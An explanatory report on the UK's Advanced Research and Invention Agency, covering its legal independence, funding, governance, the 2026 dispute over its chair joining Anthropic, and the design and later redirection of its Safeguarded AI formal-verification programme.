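# ARIA's independence and funding model, and how they shaped Safeguarded AI

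## What is ARIA, and how much control do ministers have over it?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funder that Parliament set up to back research with a high chance of failure. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme seeks mathematical guarantees that AI systems and AI-written software behave correctly. The programme relies on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Such a proof covers every case within the specification, not only the cases somebody has tested.

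ARIA is a British adaptation of DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which hires technical experts for a few years and gives each a research programme to run. Its best-known British advocate was Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the prime minister Boris Johnson until November 2020. He told MPs in March 2021 that he had made creating such an agency a condition of taking the job. The government announced the idea in December 2019, and its July 2020 research roadmap included plans to invest £800m in the new agency, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). Ministers introduced the bill on 2 March 2021. DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, gave evidence to the MPs examining it, as the Public Bill Committee's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021) records.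 The bill became law on 24 February 2022, and ARIA was established on 25 January 2023.

### The Act, section by section

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* makes ARIA a statutory corporation (section 1) that is legally separate from the Crown and owns its own property (Schedule 1). Under section 2, ARIA may do research itself or pay others to do it, in Britain or abroad, and may develop and exploit the results. It can give grants, loans and prizes, invest in companies, and lend or give away property such as patents. So ARIA could take a stake in a start-up and keep helping with the technology after the product reaches the market.

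Section 2(6) also requires ARIA to "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK through its economy, science or quality of life. ARIA must therefore weigh national benefit, but need not show that each grant produced any. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports a Lords hearing at which the former science minister Paul Drayson asked why most of ARIA's "activation partners", outside organisations that help turn research into companies, were based in the US. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, replied that keeping science firms in the UK was not ARIA's responsibility alone. By value, 14.6% of the research funding that ARIA awarded in 2025–26 went abroad, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026), although activation partners must do their contracted work in the UK.

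Section 3, on "tolerance to failure", allows but does not require ARIA to give particular weight to the large benefits that could come from research with a high risk of failing. Its main use is probably defensive. The National Audit Office, which audits public bodies, can examine ARIA's value for money, and ARIA can cite the section to justify having funded research that produced nothing.

Most of what remains concerns the Secretary of State, the minister at the head of ARIA's sponsor department (the ministry that funds a public body and answers for it in Parliament). Ministers keep these powers:

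- Under section 4, the minister may make grants to ARIA and attach conditions to them, including repayment.
- Under section 5, the minister may give ARIA directions that are "necessary or expedient" for national security, and ARIA must obey. A direction could stop a particular project or partnership.
- Under section 6, ARIA must hand over the information the minister requests in order to carry out ministerial functions, unless data-protection law or legal privilege stands in the way.
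- Under section 8, the minister may dissolve ARIA by regulations, but not within ten years of the Act's passing, which means not before February 2032. The minister must first consult ARIA, and both Houses of Parliament must approve.
- Under Schedule 1, the minister appoints the chair and the other non-executive board members, who must form a majority. The one exception is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who sits by right. The minister may remove any of the others on whatever grounds the minister considers appropriate.
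- Also under Schedule 1, the minister chose the first chief executive. The chair appoints later ones, along with the other executive members, and the minister may refuse or remove an executive only for reasons of national security. The minister's consent is also needed for staff pay.

Ministers have no general power to direct ARIA, so outside national security they cannot order it to fund or drop a project. But two of the listed powers are wider than they look. Section 4 sets no limit on the conditions ministers can attach to grants, and a minister who disliked ARIA's choices could replace the chair, who appoints the chief executive. The ten-year bar binds ministers but not Parliament, which can repeal the Act at any time.

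### What the framework agreement adds

Much of ARIA's day-to-day freedom therefore rests on a second document, the February 2023 *ARIA Framework Agreement* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT was ARIA's sponsor until July 2026, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over. The agreement's central promise is that ARIA, not ministers, decides which programmes to run, and that people with the relevant technical expertise decide which projects to fund. ARIA also controls the timing and content of its announcements, and for ten years it may pay 24 senior people salaries that would normally need Treasury approval.

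ARIA's most useful freedom may be that it does not have to submit a business case to the department or the Treasury for each programme. It needed Treasury clearance for only one business case, which covered its whole first multi-year settlement. It must still seek approval for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", the Treasury's term for spending that might embarrass the government or set an expensive precedent. Under the agreement, funding novel or contentious research does not count as such spending.

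At a hearing of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 September 2025 (transcript published as *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*), the Conservative MP Kit Malthouse asked what happens when ARIA requests its cash, because in his experience officials start to supervise the detail at that point. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, answered that ARIA explains what the money is for but needs no approval at that stage. Ilan Gur, then its chief executive, said that finance staff on each side handle the request and do not discuss programmes. Neither man knew of ARIA being asked for savings when Whitehall was looking for them the previous year.

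Clifford also said that ARIA had met public hostility over Exploring Climate Cooling, a programme on ways of artificially cooling the planet, and thanked the Secretary of State for an "extremely robust defence" of the agency's independence. This is good evidence that ministers respected that independence, though it comes from ARIA's own leaders and from a period when the government was increasing ARIA's budget. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a minister wants a programme stopped or the Treasury is short of money.

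The promise is also weaker in law than the Act, because the agreement confers no legal powers. The sponsor department reviews the separate letter that sets ARIA's financial freedoms every year, and can replace it if the Treasury agrees. The agreement was due for revision by January 2026, but ARIA was still citing the February 2023 text in July 2026.

Ministers scrutinise ARIA's work afterwards rather than approving it in advance. ARIA sends the department monthly financial figures, the Secretary of State meets the chair at least twice a year, and the chief executive answers to the Commons Public Accounts Committee for the use of public funds. A formal review will follow in 2032, and the department may review ARIA earlier only if ARIA agrees.

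### The money, DARPA and UKRI

ARIA's budget is easy to misread because promises, signed agreements and spending differ by hundreds of millions of pounds. The table is based on the government's explanatory notes, the 2025 hearing and ARIA's latest accounts.

| Date | Amount | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2020 | £800m | Planned investment in the new agency, as stated in the government's research roadmap |
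| 2024–25 | £30.7m | Spending in the year |
| September 2025 | About £1bn over five years | The later settlement, as MPs described it |
| September 2025 | Roughly £450m | Money committed to programmes so far |
| 2025–26 | £152.3m | Spending in the year, against a limit of £183.9m |
| 31 March 2026 | £514.1m | Value of active research agreements |

Research spending was only £16.5m in 2024–25, and at the hearing the committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, asked whether ARIA was spending too little. Gur replied that he had expected this pattern because programmes run for three to five years and pay out gradually. The next accounts support his explanation, as research spending rose to £128.5m in 2025–26, when ARIA had 15 programmes and 86 staff.

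ARIA still left £31.7m of that year's limit unused. It treats this as part of the design, because it enlarges, changes or stops projects during the year as results come in and does not try to spend the full limit. But any grant that ARIA has not drawn by the end of the financial year lapses. Parliament also votes the money annually, so a five-year settlement is a plan that ministers and Parliament have to honour each year.

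Onwurah put DARPA's budget at $4bn a year. ARIA's settlement is about £200m a year, roughly a fifteenth of that. DARPA works for the US military, so it has a set field and a ready customer for whatever succeeds. ARIA has no set field, and Gur told the committee that this breadth had helped attract people with ideas that no narrower agency would take. It also means ARIA has to find somebody to adopt each result.

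The obvious domestic comparison is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, which contains the research councils and the business-innovation agency Innovate UK. ARIA accounts for around 1% of the £20bn a year that the government had planned to spend on research and development by 2024–25. While UKRI has to sustain research across the country and all disciplines, ARIA places a small number of concentrated bets, each led by a programme director with a thesis to test, and expects other funders to continue whatever works. Clifford told MPs that a body this small could be "very opinionated", unlike one responsible for 90% of public research.

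ARIA may not remain willing to take risks. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP who had helped to set up the body that became Innovate UK, told the hearing that its founders had also looked at DARPA, but that its appetite for risk had not lasted. To her, ARIA's creation felt almost like an admission of failure. Clifford answered that Innovate UK has no risk mandate of its own and is not governed by its board, whereas ARIA has a governing board and section 3, which permits it to take risks. That is a reasonable explanation of why ARIA might fare better, but a cautious board could still choose not to use that permission.

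### The dispute over secrecy

The most persistent objection to the Act concerns two exemptions. The Freedom of Information Act 2000, which gives anyone a right to request documents from public bodies, does not cover ARIA. Schedule 3 also excluded ARIA from the definition of a "contracting authority" in the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, so the duties those rules place on public buyers do not apply to it. The government argued that the administrative load would make a small agency less agile. Critics in Parliament thought that a body with so much money and so little ministerial control needed more public scrutiny than others, and in 2021 opposition MPs linked the exemptions to the pandemic contracts that ministers had awarded without competition.

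The argument returned four years later with the parties' positions reversed, as Labour was now in government and defending the exemption. Hansard's *ARIA* (2025) records a peer reminding the minister in the Lords on 8 July 2025 that Labour's front bench had supported freedom of information for ARIA in a vote on the bill. That September, Onwurah, who had spoken for Labour on the bill in 2021, told Clifford that DARPA is subject to freedom of information.

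Clifford replied that being exempt does not mean ARIA wants secrecy, and that it would be worse for ARIA to be covered by the law but less open than it is today. ARIA does publish each programme thesis in draft and invite comments, and for Exploring Climate Cooling it also released the proposals and contracts. The framework agreement commits it to naming everyone who receives programme funding, except where national security is at stake. ARIA (2026) lists planned purchases with their value and how the supplier will be chosen, from a £35,000 transcription tool bought by direct award to £8.3m of neurotechnology research open to competition.

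ARIA must also answer requests under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004, and it publishes its replies. In one reply, ARIA (2025) answered a question about its legal duty on biodiversity by enclosing its annual report and pointing to a page. The file is numbered 17, which suggests that ARIA has received few such requests, although a general right to request information would surely bring more.

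This answers the objection about where the money goes, but only partly explains why it goes there. Publication covers what ARIA has chosen, or agreed with its sponsor department, to release. Under freedom of information law, an outsider could request material ARIA had not thought of publishing or would rather not publish, such as the internal case for ending a project, and could appeal to a regulator if ARIA refused. The environmental rules give that right only for environmental information, which helps people investigating climate experiments but is of little use for investigating an AI programme. A request to the sponsor department can reach only the papers it already holds, because ARIA is not expected to supply more under the framework agreement. Clifford's comparison also omits what his critics were asking for, which was that ARIA keep publishing as it does now and the public have a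 right to request the rest. DARPA's record suggests that an agency of this kind can operate under such a law, though DARPA has a far larger budget to pay for the paperwork.

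## Who runs ARIA, and what can a programme director decide?

ARIA passes most of the freedom that ministers gave it to its programme directors, the scientists and engineers it hires for a few years at a time to design and run research programmes. It had 16 programme directors in September 2025. Clifford told MPs that the job combines the roles of chief executive, venture capitalist and lead researcher, although directors do no research themselves. Each works with a project manager and a technical specialist, according to ARIA's *Our team*.

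The table shows who decides and who only advises at each stage of a programme. It draws on ARIA's recruitment notices and on evidence Gur and Clifford gave at hearings of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, 2024) and the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (September 2025).

| Stage | Who decides | Who advises |
| --- | --- | --- |
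| Choosing an opportunity space (a broad, neglected research area) | The director until August 2026; ARIA's leadership since then | Researchers who comment |
| Writing the programme thesis | The director | Anyone who comments on the published draft |
| Approving the budget and launch | The chief executive | Internal reviewers |
| Selecting Creators (the teams ARIA funds) | The director, with the chief executive's approval | Outside expert reviewers |
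| Continuing, changing or stopping a project | The director | In climate cooling only, an oversight committee |

### From recruitment to launch

ARIA hires its programme directors in groups about two years apart, so that it can change what it looks for each time. The first eight were in post by August 2023 and included David Dalrymple, who designed Safeguarded AI. About three-quarters of that group had mainly university backgrounds. ARIA then sought people from industry and start-ups for the second eight, who joined in April 2025.

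Gur said that ARIA looked for independence of thought and a willingness to adapt, as well as technical depth. ARIA told its second group of programme directors to develop at least one other idea before working on the one they had arrived with. Jenny Read, a vision scientist in the first group, came expecting to work on how robots see. After talking to people in the field, she decided the better opportunity was in robots' hardware.

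The third group of programme directors will start in May 2027. *Become an ARIA Programme Director* (Fisher, 2026) gives 28 September as the closing date for applications and 10 December as the date of finalists' in-person interviews. These recruits will have less freedom than their predecessors in one respect. ARIA's advert for the second group promised that directors would "retain creative control as they define an opportunity space". Gur had told the Lords that an opportunity space must matter greatly to society, be underexplored relative to its importance and be ready for a breakthrough. The directors had defined fourteen by April 2026, according to ARIA's *Programme Directors*.

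In August 2026 Fisher merged ARIA's fourteen opportunity spaces into seven. She explained in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* that directors had kept arriving at the same technologies and engineering problems from different starting points, and that live programmes would continue as planned. In its advert for the third group of directors, ARIA (2026) asks them to design programmes of around £50m each "within ARIA's existing opportunity spaces", though it still invites people who are unsure where their idea fits. The change moves the choice of area from the director to the agency. This is probably a modest loss, because the seven areas are broad and the director still chooses what to attempt within them.

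The director next publishes a draft thesis, which sets out the programme's bet and how to test it. Anyone can comment on technical and ethical points through an online form. Directors also hold workshops. Angie Burnett, a plant biologist, brought together about 65 people, including plant scientists and synthetic biologists, while designing a programme on engineered plants. Nicole Wheeler, who joined in 2025, rehearsed one of her workshops with 20 or 30 AI agents standing in for experts in different fields.

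Comments can change a programme considerably. Mark Symes, who directs Exploring Climate Cooling, revised his plans several times after talking to other people, and added rules on what applicants could propose. But the director decides what to do with the advice.

The strongest internal check comes when the director asks the chief executive for a budget and permission to launch. Gur told the Lords that ARIA applied four criteria:

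- Success would have a reasonable chance of being transformative.
- The programme must differ from what other funders already support.
- Its goal must be clear enough that applicants know what ARIA wants and can rely on it not to change arbitrarily.
- The director must have designed it responsibly, with attention to regulation, governance and ethics.

By Gur's account, approval is not automatic. He told MPs that ARIA planned to launch six or seven programmes over the following six months and that he expected to hold back at least one because it would not be good enough in time. The board oversees ARIA's finances and processes and debates how much risk the agency as a whole should take, but it does not vote on programmes or projects.

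### Choosing projects and stopping them

After approval, the director publishes a call for proposals, and outside experts review and score the submissions. The director isn't bound by the scores and judges each proposal by how well it serves the thesis. Gur described reviewers asking how ARIA could fail to fund the leading researcher in a field, and a director replying that a junior researcher's idea was closer to what the programme needed. The chief executive then approves the major awards. Directors can also give small grants, called opportunity seeds, to research outside their programmes, as ARIA's *How we're working* explains.

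This arrangement gives unknown researchers a better chance than a panel that rewards reputation would. It also concentrates risk, since a director whose thesis is wrong may choose a whole portfolio of projects based on it, and the reviewers cannot overrule that choice.

The director checks with every team each quarter whether the project can still contribute to the programme and whether the team is working with the intensity ARIA expects. ARIA rates projects red, amber or green, and Gur said that it welcomed early reds as a sign that it was learning. He gave the example of Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer whose programme aims to cut the cost and energy use of AI hardware to a thousandth of today's level. Within six months of funding his projects, Bramhavar concluded that two of them were not what he had thought. By September 2025 ARIA had discussed this with the teams and moved to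 close both projects.

In the Lords, Baroness Brown asked what would happen to a project in the same programme that looked likely to achieve a hundredfold improvement instead of a thousandfold one. Gur answered that Bramhavar would decide. Bramhavar had chosen the target because AI companies told him that a thousandfold gain would make them rethink their investments, so he would have to judge whether a smaller gain could do the same. Clifford added that ARIA's funding might end before anyone knew which of the two a project would achieve.

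The two closures are good evidence that a director will act on early bad news about individual projects. They are weaker evidence about whole programmes, which a director has much less reason to give up on. The chief executive would probably decide whether to end a programme, and Clifford told MPs that ARIA had not yet reached the stage of moving money towards the areas that were working best.

Programme directors join for three years, with a possible extension, and programmes normally last three to five. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that a fixed window creates urgency for both directors and Creators. Gur's reason for the time limits was that a thesis at the frontier of research is likely to be partly out of date after that long, so ARIA should reconsider before paying for a successor programme.

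Allison Gardner, a Labour MP and former researcher, objected that a team attempting something new may need three years just to get its equipment working, and may then spend its time looking for money instead of doing research. Clifford answered that the opposite danger was dependence on a single funder, and that ARIA would have failed if nobody else wanted to take on the work after three to five years. Gardner replied that this sounded no different from the short-term funding researchers already complain about. Her criticism would be decisive for basic research, but Clifford said that ARIA does not try to fund that, and that only a small part of British science suits its timetable.

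### Should a committee be able to stop research?

Gardner also pressed Gur on who could halt research that might cause harm. Exploring Climate Cooling has an oversight committee of international experts from outside ARIA, who can see all the information about the programme's projects. They reviewed every proposal ARIA was inclined to fund and gave Gur their recommendations. They may voice concerns in public at any time without permission. Gardner asked whether they had the authority to say "stop", and Gur said they did not.

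He called this "very important". He argued that ARIA would fund a narrower range of research if committees made the decisions, because the members responsible for them would have to be cautious and settle for what everyone could accept. He gave the same reason for limiting the powers of the board committee that looks at ethics, which hears how ARIA has approached each programme but does not rule on it.

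Gardner began with the unintended consequences of new technology and the possibility that somebody could use it to cause harm. She asked how ARIA kept control once partner organisations were doing the work. She said specialists in AI ethics favour a "go, no-go" point at which somebody must decide whether work may continue. She called Gur's explanation understandable, but added that they could talk about the subject for hours.

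Gur's argument is persuasive about choosing projects, where a cautious committee could easily reject the unusual ideas that ARIA exists to fund. It is weaker against a veto limited to safety, because a committee could have the power to halt an outdoor experiment without any say in which proposals are funded. The chief executive's approval already serves as a "go, no-go" point, but the chief executive is also responsible for keeping the agency bold, so the disagreement is over whether anyone outside ARIA should be able to stop its research.

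The right to speak out gives the committee some influence, especially over a programme that has already met public hostility. That influence depends on members being willing to speak out and on ARIA choosing to listen. Gardner suggested at the hearing that ARIA had been forced to abandon some of its climate-cooling work, but according to a correction to the transcript, no project in the programme had closed.

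### Gur, Clifford and Fisher

Gur became ARIA's founding chief executive in 2022, after the government's first appointee withdrew for personal reasons, as Computer Weekly's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency gets CEO and chairman* reported. He is a materials scientist who founded Activate, an American non-profit that helps researchers turn their work into companies. He also helped set up ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA. At ARIA he hired both groups of directors and approved the first programmes. His pay package in 2024–25 was £455,000, including bonus and pension contributions, according to Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025).

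Gur told MPs that one of his regrets was keeping ARIA too far from policy. Because nobody at ARIA is elected, he had wanted it to create technical options and leave decisions about their use to politicians. The neurotechnology programme, for example, began with almost no contact with regulators. ARIA later realised that its knowledge of the field could help them prepare for coming developments.

ARIA announced in June 2025 that Gur would leave. *A new chapter* (ARIA, 2025) says that the agency had always intended the chief executive's post to be time-limited, to keep it open to new thinking. Gur told MPs that the reason for rotating both chief executives and directors is that newcomers are more likely to question assumptions made a few years earlier. The drawback is that a chief executive may leave before anyone can tell whether the programmes he or she approved were worth funding.

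Clifford led the search for a replacement. He had chaired ARIA since 2022 and had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups. He told the Lords that his main duty was to protect ARIA's appetite for risk, because such an agency is always tempted to seek quick wins to please its supporters. He said he would be comfortable if all but one of the early programmes missed their targets.

During his first years as chair, Clifford also worked with the government on AI. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists him as the prime minister's representative for that year's AI Safety Summit and vice-chair of the expert board advising the Frontier AI Taskforce, which grew into the AI Security Institute. He went on to advise the Labour government that took office in 2024, and had left that job by September 2025. ARIA is meant to be independent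 of government, but its chair was working for the prime minister for part of that time. Nothing in the two hearings suggests that this affected ARIA's programmes, and it may have helped protect them.

Fisher, who took over as chief executive in February 2026, came from Tufts University in the US, where she chaired the computer science department. She became known at DARPA for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme she started and led. It used formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include formal verification, to protect military software against hackers. ARIA says that in a 2014 test, skilled hackers tried and failed to take control of a Boeing helicopter in flight. She later ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which had more than 50 programmes and a $500m portfolio.

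ARIA therefore has a chief executive who has managed this kind of agency before and has experience with the methods Safeguarded AI relies on. Times Higher Education reported that her record was likely to raise questions about whether ARIA would turn towards defence research, but ARIA said at the time that its mission would stay the same. Fisher told the Lords in September 2026 that the key difference between the two agencies was that ARIA "still has to prove its existence".

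### The 2026 dispute over the chair

At the 2025 Commons hearing, Malthouse asked what would stop a programme director from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. Gur said that directors could not fund anything in which they might appear to have a financial interest, but that the rules on leaving were still in development. He proposed that directors tell ARIA as soon as they began talking to a possible employer, and withdraw from any related decisions. A year later the problem arose with ARIA's chair.

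The fullest account is a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald, to Onwurah. According to McDonald (2026), officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to take a job at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) had only just become ARIA's sponsor. Its officials assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August they agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use information from ARIA to the company's advantage.

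The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She called the post a "global lobbying role" and said that holding it while chairing a public funder, much of whose research involves AI, created "a clear conflict of interest". She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having the person withdraw from certain decisions.

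Clifford resigned on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the safeguards lasted five days, which is right only if counted from when they were announced publicly, since officials had agreed them in August.

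After Clifford resigned, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that scrutinises BIST, wrote to the Secretary of State, Jonathan Reynolds, on 7 September. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked how the department had decided it could manage the conflict, and whether it had considered how the arrangement would look to Parliament and the public. He also asked the government to publish its assessment and say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies. He complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation.

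In his reply to Onwurah on 18 September, McDonald defended the original decision, saying officials had reached it under the code and kept it under review. He had agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November, under further safeguards, to allow an orderly handover. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, Clifford could not use his position to support the company's fundraising or public profile, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how BIST handles conflicts of interest.

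McDonald did not answer two of the committee chairs' main points in the letter. He summarised the August safeguards but did not publish the assessment behind them, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning, and he did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious to manage. His account also begins with Clifford's intention to take the job, whereas the rule Gur had proposed for programme directors would apply from the first conversation with an employer.

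Neither Onwurah nor Byrne alleged that Clifford had steered money or information to Anthropic, and since the chair does not choose projects, he could not easily have sent the company a grant. But he led the board that decides how much risk ARIA accepts, and he had access to ARIA's confidential plans. ARIA had been more careful with its outside advisers, who include the chief executive of Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's competitors. Gur had told MPs that these advisers had no role in governance and did not receive confidential information. Because much of ARIA's research involves AI, a chair who withdrew from every discussion that might affect Anthropic could also have missed much of the board's work.

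Ministers appoint the chair and can remove him or her, so they could have prevented this arrangement. The department chose to manage the conflict of interest instead, and Clifford ended the arrangement himself after criticism from Parliament. Fisher told the Lords on 8 September that she understood the concern but that ARIA "did not have a role in that decision". She added that ARIA's chair must not have a conflict of interest that impedes the agency.

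ARIA's independence therefore does not extend to the choice of its chair. The rules that keep ministers out of its programmes did not protect it from a poor decision by its sponsor department about who should lead the board, even though ARIA's reputation was at stake. Giving the agency a say might have helped, but its chief executive would then have been judging the chair, who appoints chief executives. An independent body with the power to rule on such conflicts would avoid that problem.

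Clifford's transition period ended on 6 November. McDonald had said that during this period BIST would begin arranging to appoint a successor, but the department does not appear to have named one by early December 2026. Whoever ministers choose may well appoint the next chief executive, since Fisher's post is time-limited.

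## How did ARIA's model shape Safeguarded AI?

Safeguarded AI began as the research agenda of one programme director, David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad". According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, he has spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is reliable. He published the first version of his programme thesis in February 2024, and the programme started in mid-2024. ARIA committed £59m over four years in its launch announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The announcement must be older than the 12 November 2024 date on ARIA's website, because it describes the first funding call as newly open and a later call opened on 7 August.

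### The original bet

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) argued that the usual ways of checking an AI model cannot show that it is safe. Testers ask the model a limited set of questions, or have skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. Even if they find no problems, the model may still fail on a prompt nobody tried, or when a user builds it into a larger system.

His alternative was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI act only within limits proved against a mathematical model of the world. On an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

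1. AI models help engineers to write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. People check both.
2. A more powerful AI, confined to a secure facility, trains a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
3. A simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.
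4. While the controller runs, software compares incoming data with the model. A more cautious backup controller can take over if the main one fails its safety check.

The proof is only as good as the model of the grid, which is why people have to audit it.

Dalrymple also had a political aim. He treated the race to build advanced AI as a game between rival players. He thought they would agree to use it only behind gatekeepers if they expected this to take less than 15 years of research and yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A successful demonstration was meant to persuade them that both were achievable.

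The programme had three Technical Areas (TAs), and Dalrymple designed each to answer a sceptical claim:

- **TA1, mathematical tools:** that nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world. Teams would build a common language for models, specifications and proofs, with software to store and check them. Social scientists would study how to decide what risks are acceptable.
- **TA2, machine learning:** that training AI to satisfy such specifications would not be economically competitive.
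- **TA3, applications:** that nobody would use the result. Teams would try it on problems such as balancing electricity grids, running clinical trials and managing supply chains.

Public comments on the first version led Dalrymple to fund initial work on applications sooner, so that users' needs could influence the tools, but the central bet stayed the same.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who shared Dalrymple's interest in guarantees, joined as scientific director on 7 August 2024. In *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), ARIA said he would advise the whole programme, with a focus on machine learning and applications. He no longer appears to hold the post, though neither side seems to have announced a departure. ARIA does not include him in its current programme team, and his website lists roles at the AI safety non-profit LawZero and the research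 institute Mila but none at ARIA.

### The money: planned, awarded and cancelled

The table compares ARIA's plans with what it later funded. ARIA's guidance for applicants gives the theory budget, and its *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the funding call for applications projects, gives the budgets for both phases of TA3. Innovate UK Business Connect, a network that advertises research funding, published the total for software and interfaces and the total for social science. The count of applications teams is from the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

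| Part of the programme | Planned | Awarded | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TA1: theory | Up to £3.5m in the first year, for 10–16 projects | 22 projects | 15 still active in August 2026 |
| TA1: software and interfaces | £14.2m for 3–6 teams | Fully funded by May 2026 | Expanded |
| TA1: social science | £3.4m for 2–6 teams | Six teams | Part of the current programme |
| Original TA2, phase 1 | £1m for up to five teams | "A handful" of teams | Teams prepared bids for phase 2 |
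| Original TA2, phase 2 | £18m for one non-profit | Nothing | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Original TA3, phase 1 | £5.4m for about ten teams | Nine teams | ARIA let the projects finish |
| Original TA3, phase 2 | £8.2m–£8.4m for 2–4 teams | Nothing | Cancelled in 2026 |
| New TA2: cybersecurity | £20m | £22m for eight projects | Under way, with a further call open |

The two cancelled phases were worth about £26m, nearly 45% of the programme's budget. ARIA still describes Safeguarded AI as a £59m programme, but the surviving parts of the original plan (£27.5m), the money moved from machine learning to tools (£18m) and the cybersecurity funding (£22m) add up to about £67m. Some early grants may have cost less than planned, or ARIA may have added money. It does not appear to have published a breakdown.

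### The £18m non-profit

ARIA planned to give one organisation £18m to do all the programme's machine-learning research. ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) invited expressions of interest in August 2024. On 2 April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered small grants to teams that would spend three and a half months preparing a full proposal. The competition for the £18m opened on 25 June, with a deadline of 1 October.

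The winner had to be a non-profit based in the UK. Companies and universities could create a separate, affiliated non-profit, but could not host the work themselves because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. ARIA was worried about misuse because a method for training AI to satisfy any specification could also train it to satisfy a harmful one.

ARIA's June call therefore let applicants write up to ten pages about the research and up to forty about the organisation, including its board, its security and how it would stop investors from changing its mission. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. They could propose who would own the resulting inventions. ARIA had warned in April that it might fund nobody.

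Several of ARIA's freedoms made the offer possible. It can fund almost any kind of organisation, including one that does not exist yet, and needs no separate business case for each programme. A director can put nearly a third of a programme's budget into one grant if the chief executive agrees. But public funding for a new non-profit is not unusual. ARIA's call cited the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of what universities might help to create, and conventional public funders had backed both.

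### How the programme changed course

Shortly before the October deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select nobody. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple recalled in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that this had not occurred to him so close to the deadline. They called Gur, still chief executive at the time, who agreed straight away. ARIA published this account on 28 November 2025, along with a plan to expand the mathematical tools.

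The rest of the programme changed over the following year:

- **Early 2026:** ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications and made cybersecurity the main focus of that area. It let the first-phase projects finish and considered extensions for a few.
- **Early 2026:** Dalrymple became technical adviser and Ammann became programme director. ARIA's notices of this change and the cancellation are undated, but both came before the new thesis in May.
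- **May 2026:** Ammann published a new thesis. It renumbered the Technical Areas, so that TA1 is now tooling and TA2 is applications.
- **18 May to 1 July 2026:** ARIA invited cybersecurity proposals, offering £2.5m–£3.5m per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.
- **By December 2026:** ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22m in total.

Ammann still holds the post. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*, a current list of its small grants, includes a portfolio under her name, and *Nora Ammann*, her profile at the AI safety research programme MATS, lists her as programme director. She had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began, and ARIA says she had effectively been running it alongside Dalrymple. Unless ARIA had extended it, his three-year term would have ended by about August 2026 anyway.

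The eight projects will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. They range from systems for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call described teams working in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking what they build. HACMS, Fisher's programme at DARPA, had already shown that such proofs could work, but they took so much labour that few systems had them. ARIA is betting that AI can reduce that labour enough to make proofs practical for software in everyday use.

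Dalrymple was already considering cybersecurity in November 2025, about three months before Fisher took over at ARIA. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. ARIA attributes the change to progress in AI.

### Was ARIA right to change the plan?

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant because Dalrymple no longer thought specialised AI was necessary. He had expected to need a dedicated team to train models that could use the programme's tools. By late 2025, four or five leading AI models in a row had exceeded his expectations. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He concluded that commercial models would soon have many of the skills he had planned to pay for.

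Later evidence supports him. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. That test covers only writing software, but her reading list also includes work on AI that solved olympiad problems with proofs a computer could check.

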